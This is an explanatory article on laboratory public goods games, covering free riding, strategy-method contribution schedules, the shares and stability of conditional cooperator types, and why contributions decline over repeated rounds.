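# Conditional cooperation in public goods games, and what free riding reveals about preferences and beliefs

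## What is a public goods game, and why would a selfish player contribute nothing?

A public good, such as clean air or national defence, is something people can benefit from whether or not they helped pay for it. Such goods are hard to fund through voluntary payments because people who pay nothing still enjoy them. Economists study this problem in the laboratory with the public goods game. Each player receives some money, called the endowment, and chooses how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including any who put in nothing. Contributing nothing while sharing in what others contribute is called free riding, whatever the player's motive.

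Ledyard's (1993) survey of the early experiments, *Public Goods*, describes a simple version of the game. Four students get $5 each. Without talking, each puts between $0 and $5 in an envelope. The experimenter adds up the contributions, doubles the total and splits it equally among the four. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $10. But each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the student who gave it, so a student who wants as much money as possible keeps all $5.

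### The payoffs in the standard game

The standard design has four players with 20 tokens each. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used it with 140 students in Zurich. A token that a player keeps is worth one point to that player. A token that a player contributes pays 0.4 points to each of the four, the contributor included. Writing g₁ to g₄ for the four contributions, player i earns

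πᵢ = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

The 0.4 is the marginal return, the number of points a player gets back from each token they contribute. Since all four players receive 0.4 points, each contributed token is worth 1.6 points to the group.

| Situation | Total in the pot | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four contribute 20 | 80 | 0 + 32 = 32 | – |
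| Nobody contributes | 0 | – | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes 0 | 60 | 0 + 24 = 24 | 20 + 24 = 44 |
| One contributes 20, three contribute 0 | 20 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 20 + 8 = 28 |

Everyone is better off in the first row than in the second. But the free rider in the third row earns 12 points more than anyone in the first, while the other three each earn 8 points less, and the group's total falls from 128 to 116. In the last row, the only player who contributes ends up with 8 points, compared with the 20 they would have earned by also contributing nothing.

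The same incentive applies when the others contribute only some of their tokens. In one of the practice questions in Fischbacher and Gächter's *Web Appendix*, the other three players contribute 30 tokens in total. A player who then contributes nothing earns 32 points, while one who contributes 8 tokens earns 27.2 and one who contributes 15 earns 23. Each token contributed lowers the player's own earnings by 0.6 points, because the player gives up one point and gets 0.4 back.

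The same thing is visible if one collects a player's own tokens in the formula:

πᵢ = 20 − 0.6 × gᵢ + 0.4 × (sum of the other three contributions).

Player i has no control over the last term and, whatever its size, earns the most when gᵢ is zero. Game theorists call this choice a dominant strategy because it gives a player the highest return no matter what the others do. In this literature, a "selfish player" is someone who cares only about their own earnings and understands how the game determines them. Such a player will contribute nothing and doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do.

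Other group sizes and multipliers give the same dilemma as long as the multiplier, M, is above 1 and below the number of players, N. The experimenter multiplies the pot by M and divides it equally, so a player's marginal return from each token contributed is M/N. Because this is below 1, a player earns the most by keeping everything, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything. The standard game has M = 1.6 and N = 4. If M were greater than N, players would get back more than one token for each token they contributed, and a selfish player would contribute all 20.

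Other collective problems have a threshold. Ledyard describes an experiment by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues in which each of seven people could give up $5 or keep it, and everyone received $10 if enough of them gave. Suppose the group needs three contributors and exactly two others have given. A selfish seventh person should contribute, because they will then leave with $10 instead of $5. If three others have already given, the same person should keep the money and leave with $15. Self-interest alone therefore makes people care what others will do in a threshold game, but not in the linear game. This makes the linear game more useful for studying cooperation, because if people's contributions rise with what they expect from others, selfishness combined with a correct understanding of the payoffs cannot be the explanation, at least in a single round.

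### One round or many

In a one-shot game, the players choose once. In a repeated game, they make the same decision several times, often ten, and usually find out after each round how much their group contributed. Repetition lets people learn, but it may also give a selfish player a reason to contribute, because contributing now might persuade the others to contribute later.

A known last round removes that reason, at least in theory. When players know there are ten rounds, a selfish player contributes nothing in round ten because there are no later rounds to influence. If everybody will contribute nothing in round ten regardless of what happens in round nine, a selfish player has no reason to contribute in round nine either. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so selfish players are predicted to contribute nothing in all ten.

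The argument also requires selfish players to be confident that the others are selfish and will reason the same way. Ledyard points out that if there is even a small chance of meeting someone who does not play the dominant strategy, fully rational, selfish players may contribute most of their tokens early on and stop as the end approaches. So early contributions within a fixed group do not by themselves refute selfishness.

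Without a known end, cooperation can be an equilibrium even among selfish players, as *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* explains for infinitely repeated games. Suppose that, with the standard payoffs, all four players contribute 20 each round until someone fails to, and then contribute nothing from the next round on. A player who free rides gains 12 points once (44 instead of 32) and loses 12 points in every later round (20 instead of 32). If each round is followed by another with probability one half, a player can expect one later round on average, so the gain and loss cancel. With any higher probability, cooperating earns more than free riding. This is why it matters whether the experimenter announced the number of rounds.

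Experimenters reshuffle the groups between rounds to give players experience of the game without a shared future. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, introduced this method to public goods games. He compared "Partners", who stayed in the same group of five for ten rounds, with "Strangers", whom a computer assigned to new groups after every round. Partners contributed less than Strangers, the opposite of what we would predict if players were contributing to build a reputation. Out of an endowment of 50 tokens, Partners' average contribution fell from 24.1 in the first round to 5.8 in the tenth, while Strangers' fell from 25.4 to 12.2.

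That result has not held up as a general rule. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) collected thirteen comparisons. Strangers gave more in four, Partners gave more in five, and neither gave more in the other four. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies with 711 groups and found that keeping groups fixed significantly raised contributions. Reputation may well explain some of the giving in fixed groups, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation, since Strangers also give a lot.

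Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled the groups across their ten rounds. With about 24 people in a session, a player had a 72 percent chance of meeting some other player again but only a 2.6 percent chance of being in the same group of four again. Play was anonymous, so players could not recognise each other. The rounds were therefore close to ten separate one-shot games, and the selfish prediction of zero applies to each with little need to reason backward from the last round.

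### What people do

People contribute far more than zero at first and then less as the game goes on, and any account of the game has to explain both facts.

On the first, Ledyard puts the usual total at 40 to 60 percent of what the group could contribute. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West later assembled a much larger collection of 237 games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. They found an average first contribution of 49 percent, which would be just under 10 of the 20 tokens in the standard game.

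On the second, contributions in the same 237 games fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points per round, or about half a token in the standard game. At that constant rate, contributions would be roughly 27 percent in round ten. In some experiments contributions do fall to near zero before a known end, as writers on the subject sometimes describe, but that description overstates the average decline.

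The decline explains why the first researchers reported accurate results that seemed to contradict each other. In the late 1970s, the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames had people decide only once and found that they contributed around half of their resources or somewhat less, depending on the design. Economists who expected free riding ran their own versions with repeated rounds. In one of these, by Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott, first-round contributions gave the group 50 percent of its maximum payoff, much as in the one-shot studies, but by the fifth round this had fallen to 9 percent.

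How far contributions fall depends on the payoffs. Ledyard gives round-by-round figures for a 1984 experiment by Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas that used two marginal returns. Contributions fell from 43 percent in the first round to 17 percent in the tenth when the return was 0.3, but only from 60 percent to 57 when it was 0.75. Contributing nothing is the dominant choice in both cases, so a theory with only selfish, well-informed players cannot explain the difference.

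Averages also hide groups whose contributions do not decline, although decline is typical in these games. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran ten rounds with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, in fixed, anonymous groups of five. The endowment of up to 12 lempiras a round was a substantial sum where people live on about 50 a day. Contributions split early into a low path and a high path and converged little afterwards, although groups dropped from high to low more often than they rose. Groups in which about 60 percent of players contributed above the norm at the start were very likely to finish high.

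### Preference, belief and understanding

A player's contribution is a single number that depends on preferences, beliefs and understanding of the payoffs. Preferences are how much the player cares about money, about what the others earn, or about doing a fair share. Beliefs are what the player expects the others to contribute. Economists call a failure to understand the payoffs confusion.

Different combinations of preferences and beliefs can produce the same contribution. Suppose a player is happy to match the others' average contribution. If she expects them to average 10 tokens, she contributes 10, and if she expects nothing from them, she contributes nothing. In the second case, her record is identical to that of a player who would never contribute. Contributing nothing is also sensible for her, since a player who contributes 20 tokens alone ends up with 8 points.

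Large contributions are ambiguous too. Someone who cares only about money, but who mistakes the group's 1.6 points per token for his own return, will contribute all 20 tokens and appear very generous. A confused player may simply pick a number near the middle. Ledyard raises this as a natural explanation for average contributions of 40 to 60 percent, since enough confused players choosing at random would produce about the same average as a group of partly altruistic players.

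A selfish player who understands a one-shot linear game contributes nothing, whatever he expects others to contribute. Researchers can therefore learn about why people contribute by checking whether their contributions vary with their beliefs. Chaudhuri (2010), in *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, a survey of work after Ledyard's, reports that many participants contribute more when they believe that their group contributes more on average. Economists use the term "conditional cooperators" for people who contribute more when others do. Someone who follows this pattern cannot both be selfish and fully understand the game. He may match others because it seems fair, or because he wrongly thinks that matching makes him money, and the pattern alone does not show which.

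Fischbacher and Gächter tried to measure the three inputs separately. They asked participants what they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, paid them for accurately guessing what the others would actually contribute, and started only after everyone had correctly answered ten control questions about the payoffs. They concluded from the answers to the control questions that participants understood the game. Burton-Chellew and West reject that conclusion and argue that much of what looks like cooperation comes from people who have not yet learned which choice earns them the most money.

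Is a player who contributes nothing unwilling to cooperate, or willing but expecting that the others won't? How far can we tell from people's contributions if some of them have also misunderstood the payoffs?

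## How many people contribute only if others do?

Researchers can tell an unwilling player from a pessimistic one by asking both what they would contribute if the others averaged zero tokens, one token, two tokens and so on. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) did this with real money at stake in *Are people conditionally cooperative*. They adapted the economist Reinhard Selten's strategy method, in which people state in advance how they would respond to each situation they might face, and the experimenter carries out the response that applies.

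### How the strategy method works

Participants played a standard public goods game. After answering control questions about the payoffs, each player made two decisions without knowing what the others had chosen.

The first was a contribution of 0 to 20 tokens, which Fischbacher and colleagues call the unconditional contribution. The second was a table with 21 rows, one for each possible average contribution by the other three players, rounded to a whole number. In each row, the player entered what they would contribute if the others averaged that amount. These 21 answers are the player's contribution schedule.

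When everyone had finished, a participant threw a four-sided die to choose one member of each group. That member contributed according to their schedule, and the other three made their unconditional contributions.

Suppose the unconditional contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the die selects the player who chose 10. The other three contributions average 6 tokens, so the experimenter looks up that row in the selected player's table. If she entered 5 there, she contributes 5 instead of her original 10. The pot holds 23 tokens and each player receives 9.2 points from it, so she ends up with 24.2 points.

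Each player had a one in four chance of contributing according to their schedule and a three in four chance of making their unconditional contribution. Choosing either carelessly could therefore cost them money, although any single row of the schedule was unlikely to matter.

A player filling in the row for an average contribution of 6 doesn't have to guess what the others will do, because the answer only counts if the others average 6. Pessimism about the others therefore can't explain a zero in that row. Suppose two players both contribute nothing in an ordinary game, but in the table one enters zero in all 21 rows and the other matches the others' average in every row. The first is unwilling to contribute, while the second contributed nothing in the ordinary game only because they expected the others to contribute nothing.

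Reputation can't explain a rising schedule either, because the participants knew they would play only once. Confusion can still explain some rising schedules, since people may submit one if they wrongly think that matching others' contributions earns them more money.

Here are simplified schedules for four kinds of player.

| Others' average | Free-rider type | Perfect matcher | Imperfect conditional cooperator | Triangle contributor |
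| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Free riders contribute nothing, however much the others contribute. Perfect matchers contribute the others' average. Imperfect conditional cooperators also contribute more when others do, but less than that average. Triangle contributors match the others up to about half the endowment, then contribute less as the others contribute more.

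If the others contribute nothing, all four players contribute nothing and can't be told apart. If the others each contribute 20, the free-rider type and the triangle contributor still can't be told apart, because both keep everything and earn 44 points. The imperfect conditional cooperator earns 38 and the perfect matcher 32.

### What the Zurich students chose

Fischbacher and colleagues ran the experiment with 44 first-year students in Zurich, none of them studying economics, who earned about $21 on average. Half of them (22) were conditional cooperators. Another 13 (30 percent) were free riders, which the paper's abstract rounds up to a third. Six were triangle contributors. Of the remaining three, one contributed a single token in every row and two had no recognisable pattern.

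Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' average contribution exactly at every level. In the conditional cooperators' contribution tables, 11.9 percent of entries were above that average, so most departures from exact matching saved the player money. Fischbacher and colleagues call this conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias.

The students' unconditional contributions mostly fit their schedules. Conditional cooperators contributed 8.4 tokens on average, and free-rider types contributed 2.0. It is odd that the free-rider types contributed anything. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that a selfish player might contribute to raise the contribution of the player whose schedule counts, but this loses points if that player is a perfect matcher. An extra token raises the average of the three unconditional contributions by a third of a token, so the matcher adds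 about a third of a token, and the selfish player gets back about 0.53 points for a token worth one point. The selfish player would gain only if the player whose schedule counts responded much more steeply. Mistakes or some other motive seem more likely, and the wide spread around the average suggests that a few people made most of the free-rider types' contributions.

These shares are imprecise because they come from only 44 people. The 95 percent margin of error for the estimate of one half is about 15 percentage points in either direction.

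### Replications and other populations

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications of the experiment, with more than 7,000 participants. The studies had sorted people into types by inconsistent criteria, so they refined the definitions and applied them to all the data. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern, and free riders were still frequent. People who contributed more than a minimal amount regardless of what others did were very rare.

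The original rule counted someone as a conditional cooperator if their contributions rose steadily with the others' average, or if the rank correlation between the two was positive and significant at the 1 percent level. In *Conditional cooperation*, Eichenseer and Moser (2019) describe the refined scheme, which uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead and has five types. Free riders contribute zero in every row, conditional cooperators contribute more as others do, and unconditional cooperators contribute the same positive amount throughout. The other two types are triangle contributors and a residual group. The Zurich student who offered one token in every row would count as an unconditional cooperator under this scheme, even though they kept 19 of their 20 tokens.

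*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of conditional cooperators was similar across the pooled studies, although they used different group sizes and marginal returns. The share does vary with who takes part. In *Measuring conditional cooperation*, Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about as many conditional cooperators among Russian participants as in Zurich, but a different mix of the other types. Eichenseer and Moser recruited 232 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Under the refined definitions, 79 percent were conditional cooperators and 14 percent were free-rider types. An earlier American sample collected by Martin Kocher and colleagues had almost the same share, 81 percent.

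The best evidence on people who are neither students nor online workers comes from the OECD's Trustlab project. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) used it to study 7,236 adults in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the US, with samples representative of each country by age, gender and income. Participants played in groups of four with an endowment of 10 currency units and the usual multiplier of 1.6. They said how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 10. Kovacs and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's answers. The line sloped upward for 82 percent of people, was flat for 15 percent and sloped downward for 3 percent.

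The 82 percent may include people whom a stricter rule would leave out, because any upward slope counts, however slight. The flat group contains all the free-rider types, but also anyone who always gives 5 and any triangle contributor whose rise and fall cancel out, so free-rider types make up at most 15 percent of these samples, about half their share in Zurich.

Definitions matter even more for people who contribute a little. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) surveyed 265 people in Hungary, most of them university students. By the 2001 rules, 80 percent were conditional cooperators and 7 percent were free riders. The paper argues that someone who consistently gives less than the others should not count as a cooperator. It classifies the 11 percent who always gave less than a quarter of their endowment as "unconditional free riders",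 and another 14 percent, who gave more when others did but never more than the others' average, as "conditional free riders". The two groups make up 24 percent of the sample, more than three times the share that always gave zero.

| Study | Participants | Contribute more when others do | Always contribute zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 students in Zurich | 50% | 30% |
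| Eichenseer and Moser | 232 US online workers | 79% | 14% |
| Kovacs and colleagues | 7,236 adults in six countries | 82% | at most 15% |
| *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* | 265 people in Hungary, unpaid | 80% | 7% |

The Hungarian respondents also included an unusually large share of perfect matchers, 43 percent compared with 9 percent in Zurich. The Hungarians were not paid for their answers, so matching the others cost them nothing, which may explain part of the gap. But paid participants also match more often than those in Zurich did. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) grouped similar schedules together and placed 38.8 percent of participants in a class that matches others exactly or almost exactly.

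*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a worldwide sample of contribution schedules, which nobody has collected. It covered more than 50,000 people in 125 nationally representative samples. Each participant was paired with a stranger from the same country and chose whether to cooperate at a personal cost. If both cooperated, a climate charity received a donation. Worldwide, 69 percent cooperated, with national figures ranging from 28 to 92 percent. Because each person made a single choice, we can't tell whether people in the less cooperative countries were less willing to cooperate or expected less from their partners. People did expect more cooperation in countries where more people cooperated.

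### Is a person's type a stable trait?

If types are stable, someone's schedule today should predict how they will respond next month or in a different game. Fischbacher and colleagues had participants fill in the table again in a questionnaire after the experiment, and the answers were almost identical. This is weak evidence of stability, since no money was at stake and people may have remembered their earlier answers.

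Retests over longer periods find less agreement. Baader and colleagues summarise several of them. Stefan Volk and colleagues collected schedules three times over five months, and half of the participants had the same type each time. In a 2022 study, Gächter and colleagues retested people after four months, and 66 percent kept their type in the usual version of the game. The figure was 59 percent in a version where the tokens start in the pot and players decide how many to withdraw.

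Some of this agreement would arise by chance. If people drew a new type at random each time, in the proportions found in Zurich, about 36 percent would get the same type twice in a row and 15 percent would get it three times. Agreement in the retests is well above these rough benchmarks, so types carry information about the person. But a third or more of people change type within a few months, which is a lot for a trait.

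People change more when they play the game between measurements. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) had 134 participants at the University of Trento play ten rounds of a two-player game, with a new random partner each round. Players could transfer 0, 50 or 100 tokens to their partner, and the experimenters tripled each transfer. Before every round, players stated how much they would transfer in response to each of the three amounts their partner might transfer. In the first round, 67 percent gave conditionally cooperative answers and 22 percent chose zero in all three cases. Only 26 percent of players gave the same answers in all ten rounds.

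Free riders were the most stable type. Andreozzi and colleagues compared each person's first schedule with the one they used most often in the last five rounds. The two were the same for 77 percent of people who started with an all-zero schedule, 48 percent of imperfect conditional cooperators and 30 percent of perfect matchers. Over the ten rounds, the number of perfect matchers fell and the number of all-zero schedules rose by a similar amount, while few people moved in the opposite direction.

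A person who says before playing that they would contribute nothing, whatever others contribute, will probably say the same later. But a person who first says this after ten rounds may have started out as a conditional cooperator. Some who switched may have become less willing to cooperate after meeting free riders, while others may have only just realised that matching others' contributions was costing them money.

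Schedules also carry over to other games, though unevenly. Eichenseer and Moser's participants played both the public goods game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose one after the other whether to send or keep. If both send, each gets 20 points, and if both keep, each gets 10. If only the first sends, the second gets 30 and the first gets nothing. Participants stated how they would respond to each choice by the first player, and these two answers are enough to classify them by type, compared with 21 answers in the public goods game.

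Of the conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, 93 percent were also conditional cooperators in the public goods game, but so were 79 percent of all participants. Free-rider types in the public goods game behaved more predictably in the prisoner's dilemma, where 84 percent of them kept their money in both cases, compared with 34 percent of all participants. But of everyone who kept their money in both cases, only 35 percent were free-rider types in the public goods game, while 56 percent were conditional cooperators.

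Eichenseer and Moser suggest that the public goods game may be harder to understand than the prisoner's dilemma, so that confused people look cooperative in it. A simpler possible explanation is that the public goods game lets people give a little. Someone willing to contribute 5 tokens when others contribute 15 counts as a conditional cooperator, but may well keep everything if the only alternative is to send everything. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Only half of the people whose contributions rose by clearly less than the others' did were conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with almost 80 percent of those who closely matched the others' contributions.

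Kovacs and colleagues compared people's public goods schedules with their behavior in a third game, in which one player sends money to another, who can send some back. People with steeper schedules returned less than others did after receiving little, and more after receiving a lot.

Baader and colleagues tested whether people keep their type when the incentive to cooperate changes. They had 138 online workers and 152 Nottingham students state their responses in eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. In one game, a player who betrayed a cooperating partner gained 100 points and the partner lost 480. In another, the betrayer gained 300 and the partner lost 320. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27 to 48 percent across the games, and more than 70 percent of participants changed their strategy at least once. People cooperated conditionally more often when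 they gained less from betrayal and it hurt the partner more.

Selfish people who sometimes choose at random could produce the same pattern, because they would make more mistakes when a mistake loses them little money. To check this, Baader and colleagues ran a second experiment with 64 games and estimated how randomly each person chose and how much weight they put on the other player's earnings. When the partner had cooperated, 12 percent of second movers always took the most money for themselves and 6 percent always cooperated. Most of the rest changed their choices with the payoffs, and 66 percent of all second movers put a significantly positive weight on the partner's earnings. In a later version of the paper, Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait" but results from social preferences interacting with the incentives of the game.

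In Thöni and Volk's pooled data, by contrast, the share of conditional cooperators hardly depended on the payoffs, probably in part because the category is so broad. If contributing to a public good becomes more expensive, someone can give 8 tokens instead of 15 when the others give 20 and still count as a conditional cooperator. In a prisoner's dilemma, where the only choices are to cooperate or defect, the same drop in willingness to contribute can turn a cooperator into a free rider. A person's type in a single game is therefore better evidence of what they will do at that price than of how much they care about others.

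Behaviour outside schedule experiments looks similar. In Norway, *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* followed people who had given nothing in a public goods game and nothing when dividing money with a stranger who had no say. About four months later, they still cooperated much less than people who had given something. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* found that members of food-buying groups had a usual type but often departed from it on individual orders. Even members who usually took more help than they gave still helped with some orders.

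### Does asking for a schedule change the answer?

People who fill in a form with 21 rows, each for a different average contribution by the others, may think their answers ought to vary. If so, the method would create some of the conditional cooperation it is supposed to measure. The form doesn't affect everyone this way, since 13 of the 44 Zurich students entered zero in every row. But it might influence people with no firm view, and some people say they would contribute more when the average is higher even if their partners are computers that gain nothing from the contributions.

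Researchers can check people's schedules by combining them with their beliefs and seeing whether the result predicts what they do in an ordinary game. Someone who says they would defect against a defector, and who expects their partner to defect, should defect when both choose at the same time. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* (Columbus and Böhm, 2021) tested this in a prisoner's dilemma and found that people were more selfish in their stated responses than in simultaneous play. The whole difference came from conditional cooperators who expected little cooperation. Participants also saw reciprocity as the more important norm when stating responses in advance, but fairness when both players chose at once.

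A zero in the lowest rows of a schedule may overstate how ready the person is to give nothing in an ordinary game. Someone who only expects others to contribute little may still feel they should do their share, whereas someone filling in the schedule responds to the low contribution as a fact. This makes schedules look steeper than people's ordinary behaviour would be, but it doesn't make people who would never contribute look like conditional cooperators.

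The broad types predict ordinary play in public goods games. Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012), in *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, had the same people state contribution schedules and make ordinary contributions. People classed as conditional cooperators by their schedules also behaved that way in the ordinary game, and those classed as free riders contributed systematically less than everyone else. *Public Goods, Reciprocity, and the Causal Effect of Expected Cooperation*, a survey of 8,500 people in France, Germany, the UK and the US, found that raising how much people expected others to cooperate raised their own contributions, most of all among those classed as positive reciprocators.

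Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia found that people acted consistently with their contribution schedules in a one-shot game and in the late rounds of a repeated game. Most of the inconsistent behaviour came in the early rounds, when contributions are usually highest.

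## Why do contributions fall when the game is repeated?

*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review with data from 15 countries, reports that contributions to the repeated game decline in nearly every population, although the amounts people contribute differ widely. It gives the usual explanation, which is that conditional cooperators stop contributing after they meet free riders. This explanation implies that cooperation would last if there were no free riders.

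Fischbacher and Gächter argue that contributions would fall even in a group with no free-rider types, because most conditional cooperators will contribute only part of what they expect others to contribute. If everyone contributes a little less than the average they expect, the actual average falls. They then expect less in the next round and contribute less again.

### Measuring willingness and expectations in the same people

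Each of the 140 Zurich students filled in a contribution schedule and played ten rounds in reshuffled groups. In every round, they guessed the average contribution of the other three members. An exact guess earned three units of experimental money, a guess one token off earned two, and a guess two tokens off earned one. Fischbacher and Gächter kept these payments small so that players would not use their guesses as insurance against a bad round. Players saw their group's total after each round.

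Three of the six sessions began with the schedules and three began with the ten rounds. Students learned about the second task only after finishing the first. The schedules filled in before and after play were very similar, which suggests that playing the game did not change people's willingness to match others. Of the roughly 70 people in each order, 14 entered zero in every row when the schedules came first, and 18 did so when the schedules came second. There were seven perfect matchers in the first group and six in the second. Overall, 55 percent of the students were conditional cooperators, 23 percent were free-rider types, 12 percent were triangle contributors, and 10 percent fitted none of these types.

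The two tasks together give a predicted contribution for each person in each round. If a student expects the others to average 10 tokens, and she entered 6 for that average in her schedule, her predicted contribution is 6.

Average beliefs and average contributions fell in all six sessions, and contributions were below beliefs almost throughout. In linear fits, contributions fall by 0.64 tokens a round and beliefs by 0.75. The two series are so similar that a graph can't show which one is causing the other to fall.

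### How beliefs and contributions change from round to round

Fischbacher and Gächter estimated one rule for how people form their beliefs and another for how much they contribute. The rule for beliefs is

belief = 0.118 + 0.415 × (others' average contribution last round) + 0.569 × (own belief last round).

People adjust their expectations a bit less than halfway towards what they saw others contribute. Someone who expected 10 tokens and saw the others contribute 5 will expect about 7.9 next time. The weights were much the same in the first five rounds as in the last five. When Fischbacher and Gächter added the round number to the equation, it made no significant difference, so there is no sign that people became more pessimistic merely because the game had gone on longer.

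The rule for contributions is

contribution = −0.473 + 0.242 × (the schedule's prediction) + 0.666 × (belief).

People's contributions therefore tended to be between the amount in their schedule and the amount they expected from the others. The average schedule is 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token that the others contribute on average. If someone with this schedule expects the others to average 8 tokens, she would contribute 4.4 under her schedule but 5.9 under the rule. That is more than she chose on the form, but still about two tokens less than she expects from the others. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some people gave extra to encourage cooperation among the other players, even though the groups changed every round.

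The rule describes average contributions much better than individual ones. It accounts for about a third of the variation in contributions, compared with almost two thirds for the belief rule. Some of the unexplained variation comes from the 10 percent of students whose schedules didn't fit any type. Without them, the weight on the schedule rises from 0.242 to 0.443 and the weight on the belief falls to 0.545.

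### What starts the decline?

Contributions would stay where they started if people never changed their beliefs, or if they contributed the same amount whatever they believed. To find out whether the rule for updating beliefs or the rule for contributing pushes contributions down, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds with artificial players. They kept the real groupings and the real first-round contributions and beliefs, and changed how the players behaved after that.

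In some simulations, the players were perfect matchers. In others, they had naive beliefs, meaning they expected the other players to contribute the same amount as in the previous round.

| How the simulated players contribute | With naive beliefs | With beliefs that follow the estimated rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They match their beliefs exactly | Contributions stay at 8 | Contributions stay close to 8 |
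| They have the students' own schedules | Contributions fall much faster than they really did | Contributions fall about as fast as they really did |
| They all have the average schedule | Contributions fall much too fast, then level off | Contributions fall at nearly the right rate, then level off |

Under either kind of belief, perfect matchers keep contributing about 8 tokens, but contributions fall once the players have real schedules. So the decline comes from how people respond to their beliefs.

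The students contributed about 8 tokens on average in the first round. If simulated players all have the average schedule and naive beliefs, they contribute 0.956 + 0.425 × 8, or about 4.4 tokens, in the second round. In the third, they respond to 4.4 by contributing 2.8, followed by 2.1 and 1.9 in the next two rounds, and they eventually settle at about 1.7. They don't reach zero because the average person contributes about one token even when the others contribute nothing.

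That is much faster than the real decline. Real players lowered their expectations more slowly, and they gave more than they had indicated in their schedules. The fourth column below accounts for both by putting the average schedule into the two estimated rules. It starts from a belief of 10.7 tokens, the level at which the contribution rule gives 8.

| Round | Perfect matching | Average schedule, naive beliefs | Average schedule, both estimated rules | Straight line through the real contributions |
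| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fischbacher and Gächter estimated both rules from the same ten rounds they are meant to explain. The same is true of their own best simulation, which reproduces the average decline almost exactly. The schedules provide better evidence because they came from a separate task. They are enough on their own to produce a decline, although not at the right speed.

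The belief rule by itself accounts for little of the decline. Its weights on others' contributions and on one's own past belief add up to 0.984, which is statistically indistinguishable from one. Taken literally, and ignoring the constant of 0.118, this sum implies that the beliefs of perfect matchers would shrink by 1.6 percent a round. Over nine rounds, their contributions would fall by 14 percent, from 8 tokens to 6.9. With the constant included, they would still be contributing 7.9 tokens in round ten. Actual contributions fell by about 75 percent.

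Contributions fall because people match only part of what they expect others to give. People then see lower contributions and expect less in the next round, which continues the decline but doesn't start it. Their beliefs even slow it down, because someone who still partly expects the higher contributions of earlier rounds keeps contributing for longer than someone who goes by the latest result.

Under the contribution rule, even someone with a perfectly matching schedule who expects contributions of 8 tokens would contribute only 6.8. Something besides the schedules must therefore explain part of the gap between beliefs and contributions. Leaving out the students with unclassifiable schedules raises the 6.8 to 7.6, which removes most of this extra gap, so confused or careless answers may have caused it.

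Smith (2014), in *On the Dynamics of Contributions and Beliefs in Repeated Public Good Games*, questioned whether beliefs follow contributions. He used data from 64 people who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, and ran a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series help predict another. A person's past beliefs did not help predict their contributions, nor did their past contributions help predict their beliefs. Smith concluded that the two decline together.

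This is a fair objection to treating beliefs as settled before people decide what to contribute, but it weakens the main argument less. Fischbacher and Gächter's players lower their expectations after seeing what *other people* contributed, and Smith's model of beliefs also includes others' contributions in the previous round. His test is whether a person's own contributions predict their later beliefs, and the partial-matching account doesn't depend on that.

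### Are free riders needed?

Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free-rider types speed up the decline but aren't necessary for it. Their simulation with identical players is weaker support for this than it seems. Although none of the players is a free-rider type, they all follow the average schedule, which includes the zeros that the real free-rider types entered. The simulation therefore spreads the free riders' unwillingness to contribute across everyone instead of removing it.

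We can correct for this by leaving out the free riders, who were 32 of the 140 students and added nothing to the average. The average schedule then becomes about 1.24 tokens plus 0.55 for each token the others contribute. Starting from 8 again, with naive beliefs, contributions fall to 5.6, 4.4, 3.6 and 3.2, and eventually to 2.8. The decline is slower and stops at a higher level, but it is still large, so Fischbacher and Gächter's conclusion holds.

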